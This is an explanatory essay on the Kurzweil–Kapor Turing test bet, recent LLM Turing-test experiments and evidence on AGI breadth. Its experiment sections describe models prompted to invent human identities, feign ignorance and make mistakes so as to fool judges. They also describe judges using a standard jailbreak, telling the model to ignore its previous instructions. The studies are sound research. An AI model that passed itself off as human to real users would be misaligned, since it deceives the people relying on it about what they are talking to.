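The rules of the 27-year bet, set out in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), put a three-member committee in charge. Kurzweil or his nominee takes one seat, and Kapor or his nominee takes another. The two of them choose a third member who can represent a "middle ground," and the Long Now Foundation chooses if they can't agree. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints the person who best represents his views as he expressed them in 2002.

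The committee then appoints three judges and three human foils, the people whom the judges compare with the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message, spending two hours with each. The rules call these 24 hours of interviews a trial. A session consists of at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews.

The foils and the computer all try to seem human, and none of them has to tell the truth about their lives. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. First, each judge labels each candidate human or machine, and at least two of the three judges must label the computer human. Second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank (the middle of its three ranks in order) must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two foils.

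Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer's median of 3 ties foil B's and beats foil C's, so it passes this part even though foil A did better. It probably passes the other part too, because every judge thought foil C was the least human of the four and would likely label foil C the machine.

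For the first part, suppose that the computer fools each judge independently with probability *p*. It fools exactly two judges with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because there are three ways to choose the judge who catches it, and all three with probability *p*³, so its chance of fooling at least two is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 0.5, the result is also 0.5. Otherwise the majority vote exaggerates whatever advantage the computer or the judges have, so the result is 0.78 if *p* is 0.7 and 0.22 if *p* is 0.3.

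It is generous to assume that the judges are independent, because if all three know the same weakness and ask about it, they will tend to reach the same verdict. If they always agree, the computer's chance of passing is *p*.

Guessing also gives a different result here than in a test with one human and one machine, where a judge who cannot tell them apart is wrong half the time. The bet has three humans and one computer, so a judge who guesses at random which candidate is the machine will pick a human three times out of four. That makes *p* 0.75, and the computer passes the first part 84% of the time. The rules do not require a judge to name exactly one machine, but any judge who has read them knows there is only one.

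The ranking is the harder part for a very good computer. A computer with a median rank of 3 or 4 always passes, because three judges can give at most one foil a median of 4. With a median of 1 it always fails, and with a median of 2 it usually does. If the computer is a perfect imitation and the judges rank at random, its median is 3 or 4 half of the time. It passes with a median of 2 another 1/16 of the time, for a total of 9/16, or about 56%. If each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, a computer that passes the ranking has also passed the first part, so 56% is its chance of passing the whole trial.

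A real person who secretly took the computer's place would therefore fail a trial about 44% of the time, which Kurzweil and Kapor probably did not intend.

### What the rules leave open

The most important omission from the rules is how to combine the trials. A session has at least three, but the definition of a pass covers only one set of interviews. If the trials are independent and a perfect imitation has a 56% chance of passing each one, its chance of winning the session is about 92% if one pass is enough, 59% if it needs two out of three, and 18% if it needs all three. The committee could also pool the judgments from every trial, which would be fairer than any of these because it would reduce the role of luck. The result of the bet could therefore depend on a decision that nobody has made yet, even if the quality of the computer is no longer in doubt.

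The committee also has a lot of freedom in choosing judges and foils. The judges need no qualifications, so the rules allow a panel of three members of the public or one of three people who work with LLMs every day and know how their output tends to read. The second panel would be much harder to fool. A witty, talkative foil also sets a higher standard than one who answers in monosyllables. Since Kurzweil and Kapor, or people who share their views, would hold two of the committee's three seats, the "middle ground" member may well decide these questions.

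The rules require judges, foils and committee members to be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and they count "the use of an external computer" as enhancement. In 2002 this was meant to keep out people with superhuman help. Read literally today, it might exclude anyone who regularly uses a chatbot, or even a search engine. The committee would presumably take it as a ban on using such help during the interviews. That would still affect the result, because a judge could not look up a candidate's claims about a town or a school, or run the transcript through software that detects machine-written text.

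Whoever calls a session also has to select a suitable computer. An ordinary commercial chatbot would be a poor choice, since its developers have usually trained it to say that it is an AI. The computer would need to keep up an invented identity, make believable mistakes and avoid answering too quickly or too well. The committee must write instructions for all participants, which under the 2002 rules include the computer. An LLM can be given these instructions as a persona prompt, which tells it to play a particular kind of person. But nobody has settled whether the committee or the machine's supplier would write the prompt, and the choice could easily affect the outcome.

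Kurzweil, Kapor and the third committee member can each call a session before 2029 if they pay for it or raise the money. Three trials would take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the foils', so the cost should be modest by the standards of AI research. The foundation can refuse to hold more than two early sessions if it finds them too burdensome, and the rules provide for a final session in 2029. Failing an early session does not end the bet, so Kurzweil gets more than one chance and somewhat better odds than a single test would give him.

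Kapor wins by default if no computer has passed under these rules by the end of 2029. The rules make no exception if the test is never held, so Kurzweil needs somebody to organise it as well as a machine that can pass. The two men can still agree to change the rules, but only to fix an inconsistency, unfairness, something unworkable or a departure from Turing's intent. The missing rule about trials seems to meet that condition.

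### The Eugene Goostman claim

In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first computer to pass the Turing test. The program had fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations, above the organisers' threshold of 30%. In *Did someone win $20,000 over a 12-year-old bet*, Knibbs looked into whether Kurzweil had won the bet.

Kurzweil said he had not. In a statement reposted by the blog Integral Options (2014), he wrote that "we have now entered the era of premature announcements" of computers passing the test. He still believed the test was the right measure of human-level intelligence, but only with the right rules. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript of a conversation with the program, found it lacking, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

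Kastrenakes reported in *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass Turing* that Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old writing in a second language. That gave the judges an excuse for bad grammar, ignorance and changes of subject. The bet allows this trick, since candidates may invent their histories. Its long interviews are meant to expose evasions that a judge might forgive for five minutes, and a barely coherent teenager should do badly when ranked against ordinary adults. Even without the extra time and the ranking, a program that fools a third of judges would fool at least two out of three only about 26% of the time.

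Kurzweil deserves some credit for rejecting a widely publicised claim that his forecast had come true 15 years early. This was consistent with his earlier books, in which he expected machines to pass weak versions of the test first. But he gave up little by rejecting the claim, because a contest outside the bet's rules could not have won him the money. A machine that passed a two-hour version with inexpert judges would be a better test of his standards, because he would be more tempted to accept it.

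### Status and odds

The bet is still open. As of October 2026, there is no public record of an official session or of either man conceding. Tests run by other people, including recent experiments with LLMs, may change expectations but cannot decide the bet.

Forecasters mostly favour Kurzweil, though by very different margins. On Metaculus, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) is specifically about this bet, and its 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance at the end of October 2025. On Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly trade with play money, a market created by Daniel Reeves was at only 54% in June 2026, with 985 traders. A smaller market, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, was at 60% in July 2025. That market will resolve in Kurzweil's favour only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he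 has won.

The later figure is lower even though AI improved a great deal in the months between, so doubts about the technology probably do not explain the whole gap. Some of it may come from the sites themselves, because a play-money trader who is sure of the answer still has to tie up funds until 2029, which weakens the incentive to correct a price that looks too low.

Answers to another Metaculus question suggest that the choice of judges matters a lot to forecasters. The question was when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, and the median answer in the same October 2025 snapshot was May 2029. That implies only slightly better than even odds before 2030, well below the 85% for the bet. Fewer people (175) answered this question, so the two groups may have had different opinions. But the difference makes sense if forecasters expect the bet's committee to choose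 judges who are less expert or less hostile than "informed" and "adversarial" imply.

Some traders have noticed how much depends on the committee. One commented under Manifold's *AGI When?* that the committee might want more data than the verdicts of two judges out of three. Either side could reasonably request this, because a perfect imitation would often fail a single trial.

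## Turing tests run on language models

Nobody has yet held the test that Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on, but since 2023 several research groups have run shorter Turing tests on LLMs. In one experiment, judges took the model for the human in 73% of games, but in another only one of 37 judges did.

Researchers use two main designs of Turing test. In a two-party test, the judge exchanges text with one partner and must say whether it is human or machine. In a three-party test, the judge exchanges text with a human and a machine and must say which is the human. The three-party test is usually harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. Its results are given as a win rate, the share of games in which the judge takes the machine for the human. If judges guess at random, the expected win rate is 50%.

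Machines did badly in Turing tests for decades. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history, including the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. No program won its silver medal, which was for fooling half the judges. LLMs first did well in two-party tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges thought GPT-4o was human 77% of the time and real people were human 71% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret because a judge who calls nearly everyone human will miss almost every machine.

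### The largest three-party experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, ran a three-party Turing test with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They released their results as a preprint in March 2025 and in the journal PNAS in May 2026, under the title *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge saw two chats side by side and had five minutes in total. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had eight messages, counting both sides, so a judge could ask each contestant only about four questions.

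Some models received a persona prompt, which told them to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven LLMs. Other models received only basic instructions. These still told them that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them recent news and details that the human contestants would know.

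| Contestant | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules, served as a check on the judges, since random guessing would also produce a 50% win rate. The judges correctly identified ELIZA about three times out of four, so most were paying attention. Some of those it fooled said it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA.

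A win rate of 73% means that judges could tell the model from the humans quite well but usually got the answer the wrong way round. A judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, and that the real contestants might have done as well if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. That seems a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed. But the judges received no feedback between games, so the experiment doesn't show how long the model's advantage would last if they learned which cues had misled them.

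Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The difference between GPT-5's win rate and 50% was only just statistically significant. LLaMa's results are easier to compare with those from the five-minute games, because the model and the source of judges were the same. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, which hints that extra time helps judges, although a drop of that size could easily be chance with about 150 games in each group.

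### Longer games

Temtsin and colleagues argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions properly, partly because he set no time limit. He mentioned five minutes only when predicting what computers would manage by about 2000. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they let 37 judges question a human and GPT-4-Turbo for as long as they liked, which was 14 minutes on average. Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts, so the researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy. Thirty-six of the 37 judges identified the model.

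The researchers compared this result with a second game, which opens Turing's 1950 paper. A man pretends to be a woman, a real woman tries to help the judge, and the judge has to say which is which. Turing proposed putting a computer in the man's place and asking whether the judge would be wrong as often. The standard is therefore how well people deceive each other instead of an arbitrary percentage. In another 37 games, judges identified the man and the woman correctly 16 times and wrongly 21 times. By that standard GPT-4-Turbo needed to fool about 21 judges, and it fooled one. A sentence in the paper's results section swaps the numbers of correct answers, giving 16 for the computer game and 36 for the other, but the abstract and the statistical tables confirm that judges were right 36 times in the computer game and 16 times in the other.

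The experiment was careful, but the model's age limits how far the result applies to current AI. OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo in November 2023, nearly three years before the paper's latest revision in August 2026. Temtsin and colleagues still call it state of the art, and suggest that their result may apply to other LLMs because progress has become incremental. That seems doubtful, since GPT-5 won most of its 15-minute games.

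In May 2026 a Finnish experiment with a much newer model produced the opposite result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because LLMs have seen far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In earlier experiments of the same kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in the country struggled to pass as majority Finns. But of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human, and 3 were too uncertain to count either way.

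With so few judges, this is weak evidence that nobody could tell the difference. Excluding undecided verdicts, the result is compatible with judges being right between about 35% and 67% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen told the model to make each answer about as long as the human's, which removed a possible giveaway, and they acknowledge not knowing how much this helped. They did not include a weak program like ELIZA to check that their judges could catch a bad imitation.

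The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, which seems the closest yet to the two-hour interviews in the bet, but the questioning was less searching than that length suggests. Each participant was judging one game while answering questions in another, and judges asked only five questions on average, about as many as Jones and Bergen's judges asked in five minutes.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also made the test harder by having the machine imitate a particular person. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, an autobiography by one of the researchers and access to his archive of about 434,000 messages, roughly two fifths of which he had written. Twenty of his friends and colleagues chatted with him and the machine for up to ten minutes, and 13 correctly identified him. That is not significantly better than guessing, though 20 games could reveal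 only a very large difference. The rules helped the machine considerably, because each group had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and judges could not ask about things only he would remember.

By autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an LLM with expert judges or with two hours of questioning per contestant.

### Why the results differ

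Prompting a model to adopt a persona had the largest effect on win rate measured within a single experiment. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% with the same pool of judges. Without such a prompt, models tend to write like assistants, and judges now recognize that style.

The prompt may partly explain GPT-4-Turbo's failure. Temtsin and colleagues told the model to act as a student at their university and make frequent grammatical mistakes, but also to answer "in formal language," roughly the opposite of what worked in San Diego. They also asked it to pause before replying, which a language model cannot do unless the software around it adds the delay.

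The results from New Zealand and San Diego are closer than the headlines suggest. Among the San Diego undergraduates, GPT-4o, a slightly newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, won only 17% of its games without a persona. In another small experiment, which Temtsin and colleagues also review, a judge caught ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. In all three experiments, older models usually lost without a convincing persona. The New Zealand win rate might have been lower, at 3%, because the judges had more time, supervised rooms or a practice session, but these conditions all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated.

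Temtsin and colleagues found that judges were no more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones. This is weak evidence about machines, because only one judge in the computer game was wrong, which is too few errors to show whether length mattered.

San Diego undergraduates identified every model as a machine more often than judges recruited through Prolific did. The students may have been more skilful, or may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human contestant, whom they could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch. Shared background should matter less in the bet, since the judges must not know the foils, but the committee could still pick judges and foils of similar ages or professions.

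Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how much they knew about LLMs or how often they used chatbots. But the judges were ordinary people rating their own knowledge, and using a chatbot every day is very different from studying how chatbots fail.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen took the need for a persona as a sign that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish experiment suggests that newer models can work this out. Instead of writing a persona, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt. It produced a page of sensible advice, including to forget details, dodge some questions and avoid constant friendly agreement. If this holds up, the question of who should write the prompt for the bet matters less than it did in 2025.

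### Which questions helped judges

Judges in San Diego made small talk about the other person's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a standard jailbreak, such as telling the LLM to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather and human experience were among the least useful, which counts against Kapor's expectation that questions about tastes, smells and places would expose a machine.

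He may have been right about more specialised experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test in which an LLM had to pass as a rock climber. Its answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. So a judge who shares an unusual physical skill with the human contestants might still catch a machine that handles general questions well, at least if nobody has written much about how the skill feels.

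The Finnish judges relied heavily on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and it usually misled them. Sixteen judges used this cue, in a total of 23 rounds of questions. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided in the other six. Segersven and Henttonen give the example of a judge who asked the contestants what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answered in spoken Finnish that you shouldn't worry so much about what other people think. The other recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the first for the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb.

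Finnish judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or thought about what LLMs are bad at. The second approach seemed more effective, but judges used it in only 24 rounds, so its advantage could be due to chance. In San Diego, judges were most accurate when they paid attention to how contestants handled questions, or decided that a contestant was human because the contestant did not know something. To pass, an LLM has to pretend to be ignorant about most subjects, as Kurzweil expected.

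Evidence also suggests that machine text contains clues that people overlook. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. People could tell GPT-4's answers from human ones fairly well but did much worse with GPT-5's. Yet a simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 was also considerably better than people at spotting its own kind of writing.

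These were single answers, not conversations, and a model trying to pass would probably hide some of the clues. But if the clues exist, judges might learn to spot them. Frequent chatbot users were better than other people at picking out GPT-5's answer, but not at picking out the human's.

### How close the tests come to the bet

All the published experiments are easier to run than the bet, and most are easier for a machine to pass.

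| Test | Time for questions | Humans compared with the machine | Judges | What judges decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, short games | Up to 5 minutes for both contestants | 1 | Undergraduates and paid online participants | Which one is human |
| Jones and Bergen, long games | 15 minutes for both contestants | 1 | Paid online participants | Which one is human |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit; 14 minutes on average | 1 | Non-experts at one university | Which is human and which is the computer |
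| Segersven and Henttonen | 30 to 100 minutes, with about 5 questions | 1 | Volunteers from a university's list of participants | Which one is human, and how sure they are |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Up to 10 minutes for both contestants | 1 | Friends and colleagues of the person imitated | Which one is the real person |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours with each of four candidates | 3 | Three people whom a committee chooses | Human or machine for each, then a ranking of all four |

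Length is the most obvious difference. In the 15-minute games, a typical conversation ran to 22 messages while the judge held a second one at the same time. At the same pace, two hours would allow about 176 messages, and a judge with only one conversation could probably manage more. The machine would have to keep its invented life story consistent throughout, and the judge could return to something it said an hour earlier. None of the published experiments tests a model's consistency over a conversation that long.

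The measured win rates still give a rough idea of a machine's chances of fooling at least two of the bet's three judges. If *p* is the win rate, the formula for this probability is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. GPT-5's win rate of 59% gives a probability of about 63%, GPT-4.5's 73% gives about 82%, and GPT-4-Turbo's one success in 37 games gives about 0.2%.

These figures are rough, even before accounting for the length of the interviews. GPT-5's win rate comes from 150 games, so with sampling error alone, its chance in the bet could be anywhere from about 52% to 74%. The formula also leaves out the ranking and assumes that the judges err independently.

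The bet's three human foils help the machine, because they make a guessing judge more likely to mistake a human for it. So if judges given two hours were no better than the ones on Prolific, a 59% win rate would understate GPT-5's chance of passing the labelling part. But the bet's judges would probably be better. Kapor's side of the committee has good reason to ask for judges who know how LLMs write, and the results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that there are signs such judges could detect.

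The figures are hard to extrapolate to 2029 because all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Better models should contradict themselves less, and they may keep improving at imitating people if their developers want them to. But most companies train their chatbots to be useful and to admit that they are machines, so general progress in AI may not bring equal progress on the Turing test.

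### What a pass shows

Many researchers accept that LLMs can pass a short Turing test but deny that this shows much about intelligence. *RogueAI* (2026) explains that fluent, relevant text used to be rare enough to be a good sign of a mind behind it, but no longer is. Bergen, whose own experiment produced the clearest pass, now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. Cleverness does not explain GPT-4.5's win in that experiment, because with the same knowledge but no persona it lost to most of its human rivals.

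In *Science*, seven researchers, including José Hernández-Orallo and Thomas Griffiths, go further and object to using imitation of humans as a goal at all. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, they would ask whether a system's strengths suit its role, whether working with it makes people more capable, and whether its use is good for society. These questions are sensible for somebody deciding whether to use an AI system, but they don't help much with assessing Kurzweil's forecast, which is about matching people.

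The test still has defenders. Temtsin and colleagues regard a pass under Turing's own conditions as evidence of humanlike intelligence, and think the claims of success so far are premature. Segersven and Henttonen no longer treat it as a test of general intelligence, but they reject the view that passing is mere mimicry. They argue that learning to talk like a member of a community normally takes years of living in it and absorbing unwritten knowledge, so a machine that manages this has achieved something substantial. Their data weaken the point a little, because the machine's success was partly due to the judges' mistaken ideas about colloquial Finnish.

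Jones and Bergen defend their result by arguing that a machine cannot win a three-party test by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This argument depends on judges knowing what humans are like in a text chat. If judges wrongly believe that slang and missing commas are signs of a person, a machine can use these tricks to beat a real person who writes carefully, at least until judges learn better.

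Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why judges may fail to identify a machine. Its text may not differ from human text, or judges may miss the differences. Only the first would be a strong result about the machine. Their statistical model's 92.5% accuracy suggests that people missed differences in GPT-5's writing. Those differences were mostly stylistic, however, and a machine could be identifiable by its punctuation yet reason as well as any person. Failing a strict test, like passing a loose one, would therefore be only weak evidence about whether a machine is intelligent.

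In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2025) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the test can think, current LLMs pass it, and current LLMs only string words together by probability and do not think. He observes that non-experts tend to say LLMs pass and treat them as intelligent, while experts point to abilities that LLMs lack and say they do not pass. He also warns against dismissing LLMs because of what they do at the lowest level, since at that level a brain only fires neurons. He thinks Turing was right that whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence really is. He adds that people who take LLMs at face value may trust false answers whether or not the LLMs have passed the test.

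Kurzweil says that a machine that passes a valid Turing test will have mastered language and common sense as people have. The short experiments could not show such mastery, even if everyone accepted their results. Judges in San Diego tested knowledge or reasoning in about one game in eight, so most of GPT-4.5's wins came in games where the judge tested neither.

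## Whether AI has human-level breadth

Kurzweil forecast much more for 2029 than good conversation. He wrote in 1999 that by then it would be hard to name anything people can do that machines cannot. Some prominent people think AI has more or less reached that point. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

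Huang and Brockman had both been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Huang had already said that AGI had been achieved, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia. Brockman described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AI to handle almost any intellectual task on a computer within a couple of years.

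### What the machine has to match

Kurzweil's definition, a computer that can do anything a human can do, is the broadest. Taken literally, it includes physical work such as repairing a boiler. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires only "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

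The Forecasting Research Institute also leaves out physical work, but its standard for other work is much higher, set at the level of the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ..." according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

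A machine with all the abilities of a well-educated adult would still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer, so it could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test. The Institute's test covers "every" occupation, so one in which the best people still outperform AI is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. OpenAI's definition requires only "most", which means AI could fall short in hundreds of occupations and still qualify.

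### Scores on human mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities using correlations between people's test scores. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, made each worth 10 points, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. A system that scored all 100 points would count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
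|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029, in line with Kurzweil's forecast. But the whole gain came from seven of the ten abilities. Scores for the other three (storing memories, retrieving them and working quickly) did not change, and these account for 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked.

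The most serious gap is the zero for storage, which covers abilities like remembering a story or sticking to a correction somebody made last week. An LLM's connections normally stay fixed once its training ends, so it can use an earlier conversation only if the software around it supplies a record. That works reasonably well for facts, but probably less well for skills a new employee picks up over months without being able to explain them.

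Nobody appears to have published a full score for the strongest models of late 2026, though other tests suggest that some of the gaps have narrowed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%. When Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of declining to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues count hallucination as part of memory retrieval, so Astra would probably do better there than GPT-5, though its rate is still higher than most people would accept from a colleague.

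A model that scored zero for storage would reach at most 90, so the newest models almost certainly fail this definition, unless the notes that some chatbots keep about their users count as memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues also leave unclear whether a machine qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

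It is also debatable whether a general intelligence needs all ten abilities. A person with severe amnesia might score close to zero for storage, but most of us would still call that person generally intelligent. The definition seems better for describing where AI differs from people than for strictly testing whether AI is intelligent.

### Tests that the newest models have nearly exhausted

The case for breadth is much stronger on hard problems whose answers a computer can check. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the strongest models.

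Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that mechanically checks every logical step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof. Readable explanations are only starting to appear, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as open.

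Other results from that month are less certain. A Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI used Astra to write an 83-page paper on quantum gravity, but other physicists dispute the paper. Anthropic also published a proof of a well-known conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic computations. The proof passed Lean's check, but Anthropic conceded that only AI readers had checked whether the formal statement means the same as the conjecture.

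If the Riemann proof stands, machines are clearly helping to create significant new knowledge, as Kurzweil forecast. But his prediction of "little or no human intervention" is harder to defend, because VentureBeat reports that people still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and have to interpret the results.

Strength in mathematics does not imply strength elsewhere, so ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to breadth. It puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, it reported that the best model scored under 1%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

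ARC Prize's standard harness deletes a model's private reasoning after each move so that models from different companies play under the same conditions. Astra's 62.7% score with this harness is the right figure for ranking it against other models. A second harness, the provider adapter, lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves. Its 99.9% score with that harness seems fairer for comparing it with people, because human players can remember their reasoning. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

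ARC Prize says that this does not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The 37-point gap also shows how much Astra's performance depends on memory. The provider adapter solves that problem during a game, but it doesn't show that Astra could learn something today and use it next month.

### Long tasks and reliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tries to measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at at least 16 hours.

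Figures like this are very uncertain. METR had earlier estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remaining tasks could show where its limit was. METR also reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that errors in the estimated task lengths may have inflated the best models' horizons. Correcting for them might shorten the horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

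On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a larger set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued until the end of 2029, models would complete half of all tasks that take a person 25 years. Nobody could run such a test, so the trend will stop being a useful guide well before Kurzweil's deadline.

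The new set also includes tasks that depend on judgment, and models did worse on those. In one, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates this to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to successful ones. This method works well for mathematics and code, because a computer can check each answer, but much less well for choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear.

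Succeeding half the time would also be a poor record in most jobs, so METR gives a second, much shorter horizon for 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at about four hours for Mythos Preview.

Data from inside AI companies look even worse. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' real tasks on their own.

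| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these figures, the agents' 50% horizon is probably two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is generous because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He thinks the real tasks that AI can do reliably are less than one-thirtieth as long as benchmark-based estimates imply.

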